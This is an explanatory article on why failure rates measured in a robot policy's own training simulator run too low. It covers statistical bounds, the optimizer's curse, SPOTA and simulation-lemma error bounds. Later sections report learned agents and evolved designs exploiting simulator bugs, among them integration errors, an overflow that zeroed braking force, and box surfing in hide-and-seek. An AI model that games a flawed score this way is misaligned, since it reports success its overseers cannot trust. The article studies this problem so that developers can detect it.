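# Failure rates measured in the simulator a policy was trained in

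## What a simulated failure rate measures

Developers of delivery robots, self-driving cars and other automated machines train control software in simulators, programs that imitate a machine and its surroundings. Very often they then use the same simulator to estimate how often the software will fail. The software is a *policy*, a rule that turns what the system observes into its next action, usually a trained neural network or a computed table. The policy's *simulated failure rate* is the share of simulated runs in which a defined failure occurs. Its *real failure rate* is the probability of the same failure when the policy acts in the world under stated operating conditions. When developers have chosen a policy because it did well in a simulator, the simulated rate tends to be lower than the real one, and this shortfall is the policy's *optimism*.

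### A robot that must not hit anything

*MetaUrban* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator for small wheeled robots, such as those that carry parcels along sidewalks. At every step, the simulated robot receives a laser scan of its surroundings, a summary of its own state and directions toward its destination, and the policy outputs acceleration, braking and steering. The simulator then computes where the robot ends up, using physical parameters that somebody has to choose. The standard delivery robot, for example, has a wheel friction of 0.7 and an engine force between 350 and 550 newtons.

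In reinforcement learning, the simulator returns a numerical reward after each action, such as a small positive amount for progress or a large negative amount for a crash, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters by trial and error to increase the total reward. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the objective as the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later rewards discounted, averaged over the runs that the policy could produce. The expected return also depends on the simulator's own parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays.

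Counting failures requires a definition of failure, and definitions vary. MetaUrban counts crashes separately from the share of runs that reach the goal. In a simulated delivery benchmark, *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) counts a run as a success if the robot comes within 1 m of its goal in 300 seconds, and has a separate category for failed runs in which the robot stalled at a step of 10 cm or more. A robot that never leaves the depot fails every run by that standard, even though it never collides with anything. For the parcel robot, a failure here means any contact with an obstacle or a person before the robot reaches the address.

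In each run, the simulator samples a random street with random obstacles and pedestrians, and the policy drives the robot through it. The run scores 1 if the robot hits something and 0 if it does not. The average score over many independent runs is the Monte Carlo estimate of the failure probability. If 100 out of 10,000 runs end in a collision, the estimate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. Four times as many runs would halve that error.

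The average failure rate over simulated runs converges on the probability of failure under the distribution the runs came from. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses P for the distribution of situations in the real world and Q for the distribution a simulator generates. Q depends on the simulator's physics and on how common it makes each situation, such as a pedestrian stepping backward into the robot's path. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists two sources for such a model of disturbances, expert knowledge and real-world data. Either source can misrepresent conditions on the street where the robot will work.

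### Ten thousand clean runs

Suppose the robot completes 10,000 simulated runs and touches nothing. The natural estimate of its simulated failure rate is zero, which is surely too generous, so statisticians ask how high the rate could be without making such a clean record implausible. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance of 10,000 clean runs is about 1 in 22,000. With p at 1 in 10,000 it is 37%, so nobody could rule that rate out. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

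(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10,000 this gives 0.0002995, or about 3 in 10,000. The formula is common in medicine, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. For samples larger than 30, the rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and says readers should ask how thorough the detection was. The same question applies to a simulator, because its collision check may well miss a wheel that clips a shoe.

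The bound of 3 in 10,000 applies only to the simulated failure rate. It does not limit the real rate, because the derivation assumes that every run is drawn from the distribution whose failure rate is being bounded, and these runs were drawn from Q. For example, the robot's laser scanner might be unable to detect clean glass. If a glass door stands open across the real route on one trip in fifty and the simulator contains no glass, the simulated failure rate could be zero while the robot hits the door on 2% of its real trips. Ten million simulated runs without a failure would lower the bound to 3 in 10 million but would not change the real failure rate.

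Real trials, drawn from the conditions in which the robot will work, would give a bound on the real failure rate, but there are rarely enough of them to make that bound tight. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) says that most robotics studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 real trials. If no trial fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 7% after 40 trials and nearly 14% after 20. *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021) describes a four-legged robot that walked 3.2 km of sidewalk in Atlanta using a policy trained in simulation, with a limited number of human interventions, some minor collisions, and an operator who took over at road crossings. That is about eight runs of MetaUrban's average length, 410 m. Ten thousand such runs would cover 4,100 km.

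Autonomous cars need more testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same zero-failure formula to the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock.

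Real trials also wear out hardware, need people to supervise them and can hurt somebody. *Design and Implement an Enhanced Simulator for Autonomous Delivery Robot* (Tian and Shi, 2022) lists speed, cost and the protection of pedestrians and property as reasons to simulate. Simulation is much faster than real trials. The URBAN-SIM platform, described in *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), runs 256 different street scenes in parallel on a single graphics processor. Developers therefore have good reasons to simulate, but it is difficult to know what they can infer from the results.

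### Three sources of error

The distance between the observed simulated rate and the real rate splits into two parts:

real rate − observed rate = (true simulated rate − observed rate) + (real rate − true simulated rate)

The first bracket is sampling error. It comes from the luck of a finite number of runs, and more runs shrink it toward zero.

The second bracket is simulator error, which does not depend on the number of runs. If someone fixed the policy in advance, without reference to the simulator, this error can have either sign. A simulator with tires that are too slippery will make the robot look worse than it is, and one without glass doors will make it look better.

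Badithela and colleagues measured how far extra simulated trials can narrow an estimate of a policy's real performance. They tested two policies that had learned from demonstrations to pick up objects and put them down, using 60 objects or placements at a time for which they had both a real and a simulated result. They used the average difference within these pairs to correct the average of a much larger batch of simulated trials. With the first policy, 60 real trials alone gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide on a score from 0 to 1, and adding 700 simulated trials narrowed it to 0.16. With the second policy, they added up to 50,000 simulated trials by resampling about 2,100 simulated objects. Under their most efficient method, the interval had stopped narrowing by about 5,000 trials, at a width that depends on how much the real and simulated results differ within the 60 pairs. When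 they restricted that policy to three of its starting positions, the correlation between real and simulated results was about −0.05, and simulation added nothing to the real trials.

A further error appears when the policy is chosen by its results in the simulator. Suppose the parcel robot could drive in two styles. The cautious style fails in 3% of runs, both simulated and real. The other cuts close over curb edges, which the simulated wheels climb easily but the real wheels do not, so it fails in 1% of simulated runs and 6% of real ones. Anyone who compares the two styles in the simulator will pick the second and report a 1% failure rate.

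The curb-cutter's simulated failure rate was five percentage points too low before anyone selected it, and selecting it did not change how it drives. But a developer who chose a style beforehand might as easily have chosen the cautious one, or a third style whose simulated rate is too high, and across policies chosen that way the errors may partly cancel. They stop cancelling when the developer searches for the lowest simulated rate, because the search favors policies whose simulated rates are too low. Muratore and colleagues argue that any optimization method will exploit a simulator's imperfections in this way, and a short proof supports a version of the claim. More runs do not reduce this error either, and only make the developer more certain that the curb-cutter's simulated rate is 1%.

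### One simulator, several uses

Training is the most obvious point at which a simulator influences which policy survives, since the algorithm compares enormous numbers of small variations and keeps the ones that score better. There are usually others:

- Tuning. Developers try out different reward weights, network sizes and learning rates, and keep the settings that produce the best simulated results.
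- Choice of checkpoint. Training leaves behind a series of saved versions of the policy, and somebody picks one, commonly the one with the best simulated score.
- Final evaluation. The simulator produces the failure rate that goes into the report.

Before its final evaluation, a policy may have gone through three rounds of selection in the same simulator. URBAN-SIM, for example, uses one dataset of simulated scenes to both train and test navigation. Its wheeled delivery robot reached its goal in 97.6% of runs on clear ground, 52% among fixed obstacles and 49% among moving ones. Wu and colleagues present these figures as a benchmark for comparing robots and list real-world deployment among their plans. That seems fair, but it would be a mistake to read the 49% as a forecast of the robot's success rate in a real city.

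Choosing checkpoints in simulation can still be sensible. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared simulated and real success rates for a range of policies and found correlations of at least 0.897. A high correlation means that policies which do better in the simulator mostly do better on the real robot, but the rates themselves can differ. For example, simulated failure rates that were always half the real ones would correlate perfectly with them.

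The policy can also influence the simulator. Badithela and colleagues adjusted their simulator's lighting to maximize the policy's score on a random sample of starting conditions. This is a reasonable way to match the images the policy had learned from, and their paired real trials correct for any resulting inflation of the score. A developer who did the same but published only the simulated rate would have no such correction.

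### New seeds and new maps

Developers commonly evaluate the policy on simulated streets that were not used in training. They change the random seed, the number that starts the simulator's random draws, or have the simulator generate new maps. This guards against memorization, which is a real danger. In one URBAN-SIM experiment, a policy trained in a single scene succeeded in 5.1% of runs, while one trained in 1,024 scenes succeeded in 83.2%. Fresh seeds also expose luck in the choice of a checkpoint. If a developer tests fifty checkpoints on 200 runs each and picks the best, that checkpoint probably had an easy set of runs, which a new batch will reveal.

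MetaUrban trained policies on 12,800 scenes and tested them on two other sets: 1,000 similar scenes, and 100 "unseen" ones whose objects and layouts differed from those in training. On the task without moving pedestrians, a policy trained with the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) succeeded in 66% of runs on the first set and 49% on the second, and its crash cost rose from 0.51 to 0.78. Testing on new maps can therefore reveal many more failures. On the task with moving pedestrians, its success rate also fell, from 34% to 24%, but its crash cost fell from 0.66 to 0.51. This may be because a robot that travels less far has less to hit, which is another reason to define failure before measuring it.

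However, the same program generated all 100 unseen scenes. In MetaUrban, a central controller steers the walking pedestrians and guarantees that they don't collide with one another or with anything it has identified as an obstacle. They take new routes on a new map, but the guarantee still holds. The simulator behind *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) generates random paths, intersections, walls, obstacles and pedestrians throughout training, and in every one of those environments the robot's body moves at exactly the commanded sideways and turning speeds. A real legged robot won't always do that on wet pavement. If a policy depends on exact movement or on pedestrians who never collide with anything, its performance won't drop on new maps from the same simulator, however many are tested.

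Randomizing the physics as well as the maps tests the policy on a range of masses and friction values, but that range is also part of the simulator. Muratore and colleagues say their measure of transferability applies to a new target "from the same distribution" as the training settings. Applying it to a real sidewalk assumes that the sidewalk belongs to that distribution, and drawing more settings from the simulator cannot test this assumption. To expose an error that all the maps share, a developer needs real trials or a separately built simulator without that error.

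## How optimization turns simulator errors into optimism

The curb-cutting robot won its comparison because the simulator had an error that happened to favor it. Picking the policy with the lowest simulated failure rate would still produce optimism in a better simulator, one that overestimated failure rates for some policies and underestimated them for others, with an average error of zero.

Suppose two policies for the parcel robot each hit something in 4% of real runs. Because of simulator error, each policy's simulated rate is either 2% or 6%, with equal probability and independently of the other, so each simulated rate is right on average. The developer keeps the policy with the lower simulated rate. That rate is 6% only if both policies are at 6%, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 2%. It therefore averages 3%, although the chosen policy fails in 4% of real runs.

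### Deriving the bias

Let p_k be the real failure rate of policy k and s_k its simulated failure rate. Nobody knows the simulator's errors in advance, so we treat s_k as random and write E for the average over the errors the simulator might have.

1. The lowest simulated rate is never higher than the simulated rate of any particular policy k: min(s) ≤ s_k.
2. Since this is true whatever the errors turn out to be, it is also true on average: E[min(s)] ≤ E[s_k].
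3. Step 2 applies to every k, including the policy whose average simulated rate is lowest: E[min(s)] ≤ min(E[s_k]).

The expected minimum of noisy estimates is thus at most the minimum of their expectations. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a curved function to the function of the average. If the simulator is right on average about each policy, so that E[s_k] = p_k, the lowest simulated rate is on average no higher than the lowest real rate among the candidates. The two are equal only if the same policy has the lowest simulated rate under practically all possible errors, in which case the errors do not affect the choice.

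The inequality compares the winning score with the best real rate on offer. But the developer deploys the winner, which may not be the best policy. Call the winner c and the truly best candidate b:

p_c − s_c = (p_b − s_c) + (p_c − p_b)

The left side is the winner's optimism. The first bracket, averaged over the possible errors, is the bias from the three steps. The second bracket is the winner's true shortfall, which is how much more often it fails than the best candidate, and it cannot be negative. Simulator errors therefore make the winning score too good and can lead the developer to choose the wrong policy.

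### Planners, analysts and roboticists

Researchers in several fields found this result independently. According to Muratore and colleagues, Hobbs and Hepenstal showed in a water-resources journal in 1989 that optimization is optimistically biased when the estimated costs or benefits in a linear planning problem contain errors.

In *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) studied decisions that must be made before the uncertain facts are known, such as where a freight carrier should position its trucks before the day's orders arrive. One of their test problems, from telecommunications, had about 10^70 possible scenarios. Nobody can average a plan's cost over that many, so planners sample n scenarios and look for the plan with the lowest average cost on the sample. Mak and colleagues proved that this lowest sampled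 cost is, in expectation, at most the lowest true cost. They attribute this to "inside information", because the sampled problem only requires a plan that suits the n scenarios in the sample, while a real plan has to hedge against everything that could happen.

They also proved that the expected bias never grows as n increases. An average over n + 1 scenarios equals the average of the n + 1 averages that each leave out one scenario. A single plan has to serve all of these smaller problems, so its average cost is at least as high as it would be if each problem had its own best plan. With separate plans, the average cost equals, in expectation, the lowest cost found in a problem with n scenarios.

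The term "optimizer's curse" comes from decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that clients who follow such advice should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. A 2026 post on a statistics blog, also called *The optimizer's curse*, credits them with the term.

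Muratore and colleagues brought the result to robot training. They train a policy on n sampled settings of a simulator's physical parameters. Write J(θ) for the expected return of the policy with parameters θ, averaged over all possible settings, and J_n(θ) for its average over the n sampled ones. They define the *simulation optimization bias* as

E[max J_n(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

Higher returns are better, so a maximum replaces the minimum and the inequality reverses. As before, the best score on sampled settings is on average at least as good as the best score any policy actually attains over all settings.

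Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult. A person is about to be shot straight up, on Venus with probability 0.7 and otherwise on Mars, and can choose only how far to extend the spring to keep the average height low. Gravity and the spring differ between the planets, so the best extension is a compromise, which gives an average height of about 30 m with the parameter values they list. If the person does not know the probabilities, they can optimize over 30 sampled planets instead. Perhaps 24 of the 30 are Venus when 21 would be typical, and the chosen extension then suits Venus too well. Muratore and colleagues put the simulation optimization bias at about 0.91 m. Using the same parameter values, the true average height with the chosen extension also works out at about 0.91 m above that with the best one. The person therefore flies on average about 1.8 m higher than the optimization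 predicted, half because the predicted height was too low and half because the extension was wrong.

### A 1% failure rate that looks like 0.1%

The size of the bias depends on the size of the errors and the number of candidates. Suppose every candidate policy truly fails in 1% of runs, and the simulator's errors are independent across candidates. Suppose also that the error in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, roughly two thirds of the candidates will have a simulated failure rate between 0.5% and 2%, which would be accurate enough for many purposes.

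Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints Smith and Winkler's figures for the expected maximum of several normal estimates with equal true values. With ten it lies 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. Failure rates are better when lower, so here the best of ten candidates typically has an error of −1.54 × 0.3 = −0.46 in the logarithm, which turns 1% into 0.35%. The same calculation for larger searches gives:

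| Candidates | Typical error of the winner, in standard deviations | Lowest simulated rate | Real rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | −1.54 | 0.35% | 1% |
| 100 | −2.51 | 0.18% | 1% |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 0.11% | 1% |

All the candidates in this example are equally good, so the search achieves nothing, yet the reported failure rate improves ninefold. Each simulated rate is exact, as if the developer had run the simulator forever, so the improvement is not due to a lucky batch of runs.

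The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. A million would bring the lowest rate down to about 0.035%. The bias is more sensitive to the size of the errors. If their standard deviation were 0.6 instead of 0.3, ten candidates would bring the lowest rate down to 0.12%, about the same as 1,000 candidates at 0.3.

A developer has only one simulator, and its errors are fixed. The average over the errors it might have had describes what to expect before anybody has compared the simulator with reality. A particular project can be an exception, but with ten candidates the lowest simulated rate exceeds 1% only if all ten errors are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

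Independence is a stronger assumption. Training compares policies that differ only slightly, and if the simulator is wrong about one of them, it is probably wrong about its neighbors in the same way. Smith and Winkler use a pair of options much like the two 4% policies above to show that positive correlation between errors reduces the disappointment and perfect correlation removes it. An error that halves the simulated failure rate of every policy doesn't change their ranking or add to the selection effect, although the reported rate is still half the real one. A million training updates may therefore amount to far fewer than a million independent candidates, and I know of no general way to count them. The selection effect depends on whether the search can reach policies whose errors are large and favorable.

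The effect is smaller when the candidates truly differ, because a clearly better policy wins on its merits. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the original paper overstated this reduction because an error in its simulation made the disappointment look too small. The corrected figures cover three options with evenly spaced true values. For the robot, suppose three policies truly fail in 0.5%, 1% and 2% of runs, so that neighbors are one standard deviation apart. The developer then picks the best one 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for three equal policies. The winner's simulated failure rate is typically about 30% below its real one. The uncorrected figure of 0.22 would have implied about 14%.

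Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat every estimate with skepticism in proportion to its likely error. Suppose the real rates of 100 candidates also vary by about a factor of two around 1%, as much as the simulator's errors do. The lowest simulated rate will typically be about 0.09%. Half of the variation between candidates is error, so a Bayesian analysis moves the lowest estimate halfway back toward 1% on the logarithmic scale, to about 0.29%. Ben-Haim objects that an analyst needs a source for these probability distributions. For a simulator, a developer would need to know how large its errors are, and can hardly learn this without real trials.

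### Too few settings, or the same error in all of them

Mak and colleagues found that the bias shrinks with more samples, so training on more settings reduces one source of the optimism. With ten sampled friction values, a policy can benefit if eight of them happen to be high, but with 10,000 values such chance imbalances are small. More settings don't help with an error that all of them share. If wheels climb curbs too easily in every setting, a policy that cuts across curbs will score too well in all 10,000.

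The 1% example shows both effects together. Suppose a developer scores 100 candidates on ten settings each. Luck in the choice of settings adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.18, and errors common to every setting add one of 0.24. The two errors are independent, so their combined standard deviation is √(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.3, and the lowest simulated rate is typically 0.18%, as in the table. With 1,000 settings, the part due to luck falls to 0.018 and the lowest rate rises to 0.25%, where it would remain even with unlimited settings.

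Using more settings reduces the total optimism but slightly increases the part that comes from errors common to all settings. If the developer chose the winner on ten settings and then tested it on a very large fresh batch, its simulated failure rate would typically be 0.33%, because only the common errors would carry over. The winner of a search over unlimited settings shows 0.25% on the same test. Unlimited settings remove the luck from the scores, so the search selects more precisely for the simulator's common error, which is all that remains here.

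### SPOTA

Muratore and colleagues built a training method, Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA), that keeps sampling more settings until the optimism from having too few of them is small. Each round has four steps:

1. SPOTA samples some settings and trains a candidate policy on them.
2. It samples new settings 20 times over, and each time trains a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate.
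3. It runs the candidate and each reference on the reference's own settings, with the same starting positions and sensor noise. The difference in return is an estimate of the *optimality gap*, the distance between the candidate and the best possible policy.
4. It computes an upper 95% confidence bound on the average gap by resampling the differences. If the bound is below a chosen threshold, training stops. Otherwise the next round uses more settings.

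The references were trained on the test's settings and the candidate was not, so they have the inside information that Mak and colleagues describe. As a result, the estimated gap exceeds the true gap on average, and Muratore and colleagues prove that the excess is exactly the simulation optimization bias. The estimated gap is therefore the candidate's true shortfall plus this bias, which are also the two parts of a winner's optimism. If the estimate is small, both are small, at least within the simulator.

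SPOTA depends on good references. The proof requires each reference to be the best possible policy for its settings, but reinforcement learning often finds only a decent one. A poor reference makes the gap look small, and sometimes it does worse than the candidate, which would make the gap negative. In that case, SPOTA substitutes a better reference if it has one and otherwise counts the gap as zero. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every round trains 21 policies and only one of them is a candidate for use.

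Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two laboratory machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the center, and the Cart-Pole drives a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. They compared SPOTA with EPOpt, which also trains on randomized settings but concentrates on those where the policy does worst, and with plain PPO, trained only on the manufacturer's parameter values. They ran each policy on the real machines without further training, 40 times for four seconds on the Ball-Balancer and ten times for eight seconds on the Cart-Pole.

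The PPO policies had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but two runs with the ball and every run with the pole. The policies from SPOTA and EPOpt succeeded in most cases. This is good evidence for randomizing the settings, but it provides little evidence about SPOTA's stopping rule, because EPOpt has no such rule and its policies also transferred.

The failures illustrate both sources of optimism. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the PPO policy may have failed with the ball because of friction, a parameter that the other methods varied during training. On the Cart-Pole, all the policies did worse than in simulation. The suspected cause is the cart's plastic pinion, the small gear that runs along the rail, which was badly worn. The simulator did not model that wear. SPOTA cannot detect such an error because the candidate and its references all trained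 with an unworn pinion, so wear on the real one does not affect the comparison between them. Muratore and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee that a real machine belongs to the distribution of sampled settings.

### Small errors at every step

A simulator can be very accurate and still leave room for a large error in the failure rate, because a run consists of many steps. Let e be the largest error in any single step: in every state and for every action, the simulated probability of any outcome of the next step differs from the real probability by at most e. Imagine a real run and a simulated run side by side, from the same start and with the same policy. One can match up their random events so that, at each step, the two runs stay together with a probability of at least 1 − e. After T steps they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − e)^T, and in that case either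 both have failed or neither has. It follows that

difference in failure probability ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^T ≤ T × e

If a run has 1,000 steps and e is 1 in 10,000, T × e is 0.1, and the slightly sharper form gives 0.095. A policy that fails in 0.1% of simulated runs could then fail in almost 10% of real ones.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a bound of this form for random processes in general and shows that it is tight, meaning that some pairs of processes differ by that much. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the simpler T × e version for simulators of AI agents' tasks. For discounted returns, *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) gives an equivalent that holds for any policy. With a discount factor of 0.999 and the same e, this bound allows an error of about a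 tenth of the highest possible return.

Most policies will stay well within these limits. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that such bounds assume the maximal error at every step, while actual differences are usually much smaller. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) proves a version that counts only the steps before a run ends. If the parcel robot usually arrives or crashes after 200 steps, the limit falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) finds that the usual bounds on predicted returns are also quite loose. These results give reason to expect a smaller error for a policy chosen without regard to the simulator, but not necessarily for one trained in it.

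### Why average accuracy gives no protection

To calculate the bound, developers need the largest error in any state, but they usually know at best an average. Suppose the parcel robot's simulator is perfect except at curb edges, where each step has an error of up to 0.01. Curb edges make up 1% of the steps in the developer's recordings, so the average error is at most 0.0001. A policy that drives like the robot in the recordings spends ten of its 1,000 steps at curb edges, so its simulated failure rate can be off by at most about 10 percentage points. If a policy spends 100 steps there, its rate can be off by up to about 63 points, even though the simulator and its average error on the recordings are the same.

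Training can easily produce the second policy if the simulated wheels climb curbs too well. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a bound for which the average error is enough, but that average is taken over the states the policy visits in the simulator. Each training update changes which states the policy visits, so an accuracy figure from before training may not apply afterward.

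Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make the same point about simulators that learn from data. A model may be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. They also show that a simulator can score policies correctly without being accurate on average. If a television in the background shows static, a simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy the right score. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the error in the bound is hard to estimate directly, and that the quantity such models minimize in training is often not even an average of that error.

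Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent, an algorithm that looks for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most. The simulator then learns to reduce that difference, and the search repeats. In their experiments, this reduced the prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most to the policy. The method addresses the right error, but the opponent needs data from the real system where the simulator is wrong, and for a delivery robot those may be the places where a trial could hurt somebody.

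### When the simulator is harsher than reality

A simulated failure rate can still be too high. The three-step derivation shows only that the lowest simulated rate is, on average, no higher than the lowest *average* simulated rate. If the simulator makes failures more common than they really are, that average is above the real rate, and the lowest simulated rate can be too. Developers often have such a simulator, by accident or on purpose. Muratore and colleagues, for instance, varied gravity with a standard deviation of 20% and delayed the Ball-Balancer's actions by up to 60 milliseconds. The real machine is in one laboratory, where gravity is constant, and may well be easier to control than the average simulated one.

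In the 1% example, the net error is pessimistic when the simulator raises failure rates by a larger factor than the search lowers them. The search lowers them by a factor of about 2.9 with ten candidates, 5.7 with 100 and 9.4 with 1,000. A simulator that triples every failure rate would therefore give the best of ten policies a rate of 1.04%, just above the true 1%, and the best of 1,000 a rate of 0.32%. One experiment with a learned world model (a neural network used as a simulator), described in a later section, did produce a pessimistic score in this way. The safety margin a developer needs depends on how hard the search was, so a margin measured on a few hand-picked policies will be too small for the winner of a long training run.

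## Exploiting errors in simulated physics

The example of simulated wheels that climb curbs too easily is invented, but researchers have found many real errors like it. Most are in the *physics engine*, the part of a simulator that computes how objects move and what happens when they touch.

### How a physics engine takes a step

A physics engine cannot follow motion continuously. It advances time in small steps, often of a few milliseconds. At each step it

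- adds up the forces on every object, such as gravity and the push of a motor;
- uses those forces to update each object's velocity and position (integration);
- looks for objects that now overlap (collision detection);
- pushes overlapping objects apart and applies friction (contact resolution).

Physics engines differ in the order and details of their stages, but all of them approximate real physics, and every stage can produce errors that a policy can exploit.

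Integration can create energy. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, assumes that velocity and force stay constant throughout a step. Take a weight that bounces on a frictionless spring, at distance x from its resting point and with velocity v. If h is the length of a step and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second, Euler's method gives

new x = x + h × v

new v = v − h × ω² × x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x² and should stay constant, but inserting the new values shows that it grows by a factor of 1 + (ωh)² at every step. With steps of one millisecond, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy per second, which a little friction would hide. The energy of a weight that bounces ten times a second grows 51-fold every second. Many engines avoid this growth by updating the velocity first and using the new velocity to update the position.

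A physics engine that checks for overlaps only at each time step can miss a collision. An object moving at 5 m/s covers 5 cm in a 10-millisecond step. If the object is small, it can be in front of a 2 cm thick wall at one step and behind it at the next, so the engine never finds an overlap. Engines can also check the path between the two positions, but this takes more computation.

Contact resolution can add energy too. Many engines let objects sink into each other slightly and then push them apart with a force that grows with the depth, like a stiff spring. If the force is 100 newtons per centimeter and a step leaves a 1 kg block 1 cm deep in the floor, the engine pushes the block up with about ten times its weight. In one 10-millisecond step, this adds about 0.9 m/s to its upward speed. A real floor only gives back the work done in pressing on it, but the simulated floor pushes just as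 hard when the block sank in because the step was too long.

Simulators also have rules about what a robot can do, such as where its driving force comes from and what happens when it hits a wall. These rules can allow movements that no real machine could make, even if the physics engine computes everything else correctly.

### Free energy and a vanishing force

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of candidate designs, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. They differ from reinforcement learning, but both methods keep whatever scores well in the simulator.

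One story comes from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in the early 1990s. His simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which was accurate enough for ordinary movements. When he selected for swimming, some creatures began to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated integration errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. This fits the spring calculation, where the error per step grows with the square of the frequency. When Sims selected for jumping, the creatures exploited an error in the collision code. If they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air. After he fixed these errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that did not violate physics.

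In later experiments with soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, the robots' own bodies affected how accurate the simulation was. To save computation, the simulator used a rule of thumb that gave robots with more cells a shorter time step. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and when the simulator pushed them back out, it added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, changed how the simulator calculated the time step, and raised the minimum number of cells. Raising the minimum ruled out the bodies that had exploited the error but didn't make the physics more accurate.

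Another repair was less successful. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had vetted well. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. A repair did work in the video game NERO, where robots had evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up walls because of a little-known bug in the game's engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

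Robert Feldt's 1997 work on aircraft landings is the case closest to a failure rate. When a plane lands on an aircraft carrier, its hook catches a cable, which two drums brake. Feldt evolved software to control the pressure on the drums, with a score that rewarded low mechanical stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs braked with enormous force. A computer stores each number in a limited amount of memory, so a number that is too large can roll over to zero, like a car's odometer. The simulator sometimes calculated the force as zero and reported no stress, which gave a perfect score to a program that would have wrecked the plane.

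Checking for out-of-range numbers would close this loophole. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt's work contributed to a field of research that uses such searches to find software bugs. Anyone who trains a policy in a simulator runs the same kind of search, usually unintentionally.

### Hide-and-seek

Reinforcement learning finds similar errors. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Both teams could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and the hiders had a head start to prepare.

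After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. Some 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort. The researchers had thought that locking the ramps would be the last new strategy, and Quanta Magazine reports that nobody on the team had expected the seekers to ride boxes.

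A person standing on a box can't move it across a room by pushing on it, because the box pushes back equally hard and the forces cancel. In the simulator, an agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't on the ground. If it grabs the box it is standing on, the box moves with it. The simulator worked this way from the start, but the agents played about 270 million games between developing their previous strategy and starting to surf. Long training without any visible exploit is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is sound.

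The researchers left box surfing in the game, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking all the boxes before building a fort. This only partly worked because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

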